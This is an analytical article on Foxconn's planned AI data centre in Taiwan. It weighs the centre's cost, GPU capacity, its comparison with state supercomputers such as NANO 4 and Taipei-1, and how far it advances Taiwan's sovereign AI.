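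Filling the 5 MW cluster is a good start, but the 27 MW centre would have about five times as many GPUs, and Visionbay.ai has announced no leases for it. Foxconn can use spare capacity itself or offer it on DGX Cloud Lepton, NVIDIA's online marketplace, but neither option is certain to bring in enough money.

Delay makes the problem worse because the equipment loses value whether or not anyone is using it. If US$1.4 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, the loss is about US$23 million a month. Foxconn originally expected to open the centre by mid-2026. It is not clear how much of the equipment had arrived by then, so the cost of the delay could be small.

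Newer chips could also push down the rent. Vera Rubin does more computing than Blackwell with the same electricity, so its owners can charge less for the same work. NVIDIA's Dion Harris said in October 2026 that Visionbay.ai is adopting Vera Rubin for its own AI factories, according to Newtalk. Foxconn's older GPUs may therefore have to compete with its newer ones. MODA expects BOO contracts to last about ten years, so Visionbay.ai would probably have to replace the first phase's chips at least once during its contract.

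## What does the project add to Taiwan's sovereign AI?

Foxconn's first phase would increase the number of GPUs in Taiwan by about a third and put a Taiwanese company in charge of the new ones. That would add substantially to Taiwan's "sovereign AI", its ability to build and run AI using computing, data and models it controls. But NVIDIA would still design the chips and the software that drives them, and the government has no published right to use the centre in an emergency.

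### Why Taiwan has so little AI computing

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn assemble most of the servers that hold them. Their customers are mainly American technology companies, so most of the hardware leaves Taiwan. Taiwanese companies have to buy finished GPUs, just as foreign companies do.

MODA wrote in its assessment of the BOO scheme's tax breaks that very few Taiwanese companies could build their own AI computing, and that annual budgets and slow administration limited what the state could build. State-run computing also struggles to make a profit, according to *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* (Chuang, 2026). A lack of low-carbon power may also deter investors, according to a renewable energy executive cited in Focus Taiwan's *Lack of low-carbon power could deter AI data center investment*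 (2026).

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) has itself provided companies with very little computing power. In July 2025 it planned a shared pool of 40 GPUs, Chuang and Wang (2025) reported in DIGITIMES. MODA expected to provide 163,000 GPU-hours that year, equivalent to about 19 GPUs running non-stop all year.

The government's larger effort is the Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects, a programme modelled on the public works that modernised Taiwan in the 1970s. Besides computing, it covers AI applications and research into robotics, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government hopes for NT$15 trillion in economic value by 2040. President Lai Ching-te has promised 500,000 jobs.

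The government's budget is modest compared with those goals. Lai said the government would invest over NT$100 billion (US$3.2 billion), according to Taiwan Today's *President Lai attends opening of national cloud computing center* (2025), and Anue gave 2040 as the end date. The draft 2026 budget included more than NT$30 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. Foxconn's equipment budget for roughly the same year is larger, at NT$42 billion.

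Lai and his premier, Cho Jung-tai, want Taiwan to be among the world's top five countries in computing power. A related plan for southern Taiwan, described in MODA's assessment, has a nearer-term goal of reaching the top ten by 2028. The plan provides more than NT$36 billion for computing centres over five years, which is also less than Foxconn's budget.

### The public machines

NCHC, the state's supercomputing centre, opened its Tainan site on 12 December 2025. The building has an installed power capacity of 15 MW, but its computers will take years to use all of it. NSTC, the science council that oversees NCHC, expected to have 5.1 MW of computing in total by the end of 2025 and 23 MW by 2029, according to Anue. Even if NCHC meets the 2029 target, all its computing will draw less power than Foxconn's planned first phase.

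Much of the growth is to come from a second Tainan site, Shalun, due to open in 2029. NCHC gave its planned size as 120 MW, but Taipei Times' *Taiwan touts cloud computing center* (2025) gave 9.6 MW, which fits the 23 MW total much better. The 120 MW figure may be the eventual supply for the whole site, where companies will be able to install their own machines, or it may be a misprint.

NCHC's main AI machine, NANO 4, is in the Tainan centre. ASUS built it with H200 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, and the design NVIDIA described also had two GB200 NVL72 racks. The H200 part began formal operation on 1 July 2026, according to CNA's *超級電腦晶創26系統Nano4正式營運 開放算力申請* (2026). Companies, universities and research institutes can apply for computing time, and public research gets a discount.

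NANO 4 is much faster at 64-bit arithmetic than anything Foxconn plans. It scored 81.55 petaflops on Linpack, about six times the theoretical peak of Foxconn's 10,000 GPUs. In June 2026 it accounted for about 38% of the 213 petaflops that CNA's *全球超級電腦榜單 台灣11套系統上榜總算力破213PF* (2026) reported for Taiwan's 11 systems on the TOP500 list.

NVIDIA owns another supercomputer on the island, Taipei-1, which it built for its own research centre. It lends a quarter of the machine to Taiwanese users free of charge until February 2027. The terms are in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' call for applications, *經濟部與NVIDIA「Taipei-1」第六次徵案申請須知*. A successful team gets 128 H100 GPUs for six weeks, including two for setting up and clearing out. The four weeks of computing provide about 86,000 GPU-hours, more than half of what MODA's pool offered the whole country in 2025.

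Under the loan's strict conditions, users may not earn revenue directly from the machine or put proprietary or sensitive information on it. They must sign NVIDIA's standard agreements without changes. NVIDIA's headquarters runs the machine, and users need its approval before publicising results as produced on Taipei-1's GPUs.

| | Owner | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei-1 | NVIDIA | 512 H100 and 256 L40 | probably under 1 MW |
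| NANO 4 | Taiwanese state | over 1,700 H200, plus 144 GB200 planned | about 2.2 MW |
| HGX B300 cluster | Foxconn | about 1,850 to 2,300 | 5 MW |
| First-phase centre | Foxconn | about 10,000 GB300 | 27 MW |

Foxconn's small cluster already has about as many GPUs as the state's flagship, and NVIDIA rates each of Foxconn's at more than twice the speed of an H200 in the 8-bit arithmetic used for AI.

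The government also has a national target in petaflops, and Foxconn's contribution to it depends on the numerical precision used. An official quoted in Taipei Times' *Government outlines AI program plans* expected 480 petaflops in the public sector by 2029 and over 1,200 including private companies, but didn't give the precision. The figures can't refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, because NANO 4 alone would exceed 1,200 petaflops. Foxconn's first phase would add about 850 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, more than the private sector's entire share, but about 1 percent of the total in 64-bit arithmetic.

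### How much difference would 10,000 GPUs make?

Huang Yen-nun (黃彥男), a former digital minister, said on 31 August 2026 that Taiwan had about 30,000 GPUs, according to Focus Taiwan. He compared that with about 40,000 in Japan and a South Korean plan to buy 260,000 by 2030. Another 10,000 GPUs would bring Taiwan level with Japan's current total. At its full 100 MW, the project would have at least 37,000 GPUs, which would more than double Taiwan's stock.

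These counts are rough because Huang Yen-nun's figure had no breakdown by chip or owner and may already include Foxconn's 5 MW cluster. Newer chips are also faster. If the existing 30,000 were all H100s or H200s, Foxconn's 10,000 would match about 25,000 of them in 16-bit arithmetic, so Taiwan's capacity would rise by more than 80 percent.

Taiwan has more GPUs relative to its population than Japan, with about 1,300 per million people compared with about 330. South Korea would have about 5,000 per million under its plan.

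Companies have also begun donating computing time. Wistron, another Taiwanese server maker, promised 2.4 million computing hours in 2026, according to *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours* (Lee, 2026). The company will also support Taiwan's first open-source language model for three years. If the donated hours are GPU-hours, Foxconn could match them with less than 3 percent of its first phase.

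The project is small compared with the sites where the leading American companies train their models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, projected in late 2025 that several American sites, including xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and an Amazon site in Indiana built for Anthropic, would each reach about 1,000 MW during 2026. A site of that size draws ten times as much power as Foxconn's full 100 MW project and 37 times as much as its first phase.

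The TOP500 list would not show this gap, because many owners of AI data centres never submit their machines. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centres took up new hardware.

A 10,000-GPU cluster can still train a large model from scratch. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter in use for each token of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. NVIDIA rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at about 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. If 10,000 of them averaged 40 percent of that speed, a realistic rate for a well-run job, they would train the same model in about 44 days.

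DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, would take about four days to train on the full 27 MW centre, or three weeks on the 5 MW cluster. But a training run ten times the size of Llama 3.1's would occupy the entire centre for more than 14 months, leaving no capacity for other customers or failed experiments. Foxconn's centre is therefore a poor place to compete with the leading labs. It is much better suited to adapting open models to Taiwanese data and traditional Chinese, training specialised models for factories and hospitals, and running finished models for local users.

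### The ministers' disagreement

Huang Yen-nun meant his comparison as a warning. He noted that Taiwan ranked 16th of 83 governments in the Global AI Index, behind South Korea, Japan and Singapore, and said sovereign AI also needed enough energy to support the computing. His successor, Lin Yi-jing, replied the next day that South Korea's purchases did not mean Taiwan was falling behind. Lin argued that a government that bought all the computing and gave it to industry for free would distort the market and could harm the companies it meant to help.

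Lin has a point that Visionbay.ai would struggle to rent out GPUs if the state offered the same ones for free. But South Korea is not really an example of that policy, since most of its 260,000 GPUs are for companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. Huang Yen-nun, who was the minister in charge when MODA planned its pool of 40 GPUs, also did not, as reported, ask the state to buy everything. Taiwan's government could buy several thousand more GPUs for universities and small firms without creating a state monopoly or taking many paying customers from Foxconn.

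Lin said electricity supply "should not be a problem", which is believable for the 10,000 or so GPUs he expects within a year. But a Korean-sized fleet would need about 700 MW at the first phase's power use per GPU, and Taiwan would have trouble finding that much new power, especially from low-carbon sources. Huang Yen-nun's warning is about the scale Taiwan might want later, and he is probably right at that scale.

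### How sovereign is Foxconn's computing?

Neo Yao, Visionbay.ai's chief executive, called the 27 MW centre central to Foxconn's push into sovereign AI. Chung and Huang defined the term as developing and governing AI with domestic data, infrastructure and talent. Their definition does not cover who designed the chips. Young Liu used the term more broadly in July 2026, saying sovereign AI was expanding from where data is stored to data centres and their supply chains (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn's Young Liu says sovereign AI is turning data center supply chains*).

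Foxconn has a commercial reason to like the term "sovereign AI." It is both a supplier and a company that rents out computing, and Ho (2026), in *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons*, described sovereign AI as a fast-growing market for both kinds of company.

The best argument for Foxconn's claim is that a Taiwanese hospital or chip designer could train a model without sending its data abroad, using computers run by a Taiwanese company under Taiwanese law. Alexis Bjorlin of NVIDIA made a similar argument for the island's 1.6 million small and medium-sized companies, saying they would face fewer cybersecurity risks than if they used overseas computing. The operator's nationality also matters because, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American cloud company to hand over data even if it is stored in Taiwan. Foxconn does business in the United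 States, so it is not completely out of those courts' reach, but the risk is smaller.

Foxconn's ownership also helps, because it can decide whom to serve and on what terms, whereas Taipei-1's users have to accept the terms of NVIDIA, a US company. But Foxconn has huge factories in China, which Beijing can use to put pressure on it. In October 2023, Chinese state media reported tax and land-use investigations into Foxconn while its founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan.

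The claim is weakest on technology. Taiwanese companies make the hardware, but NVIDIA designs the GPUs, processors and network, as well as CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run on its chips. If Washington or NVIDIA cut off support, the installed machines would keep working for a while, but Foxconn would have trouble repairing, updating and replacing them. Lai said at the Tainan opening that Taiwan could not rely indefinitely on foreign companies' specifications, and urged Taiwanese firms to design their own chips and networks. NANO 4, the state's supercomputer in the same building, runs on NVIDIA GPUs. Like Foxconn's project, it adds capacity without reducing this dependence.

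A war or blockade could cut Taiwan's undersea cables, and MODA's 2025 work plan prepares for their loss by adding satellites and other backup links. If the cables failed, local users could still reach a computer in Kaohsiung over the domestic network, while overseas clouds would be slow or unreachable. This is a strong argument for having some AI computing on the island. But Taiwan imports over 95 percent of its energy, and in a long blockade a 27 MW data centre would compete with hospitals and water pumps for electricity. A single building is also an easy target for a missile. Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022 for that reason, and Taiwan would also need copies of important data and models abroad.

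The government would also need a way to use the machine in a crisis. The 5 MW cluster is already nearly full, so emergency work would have to displace existing customers. Taiwan's mobilisation law allows the state to requisition private property in wartime, but officials would find it hard to take over an unfamiliar cluster at short notice. At the July 2026 hearing on the other BOO applicant's centre, a resident, Mr Tsai, called computing a national security issue and asked who would decide which companies could use it. MODA replied that the feasibility assessment would include the question. Visionbay.ai's BOO contract would be the obvious place to set out which public services come first, how quickly they get access and who compensates the customers they displace.
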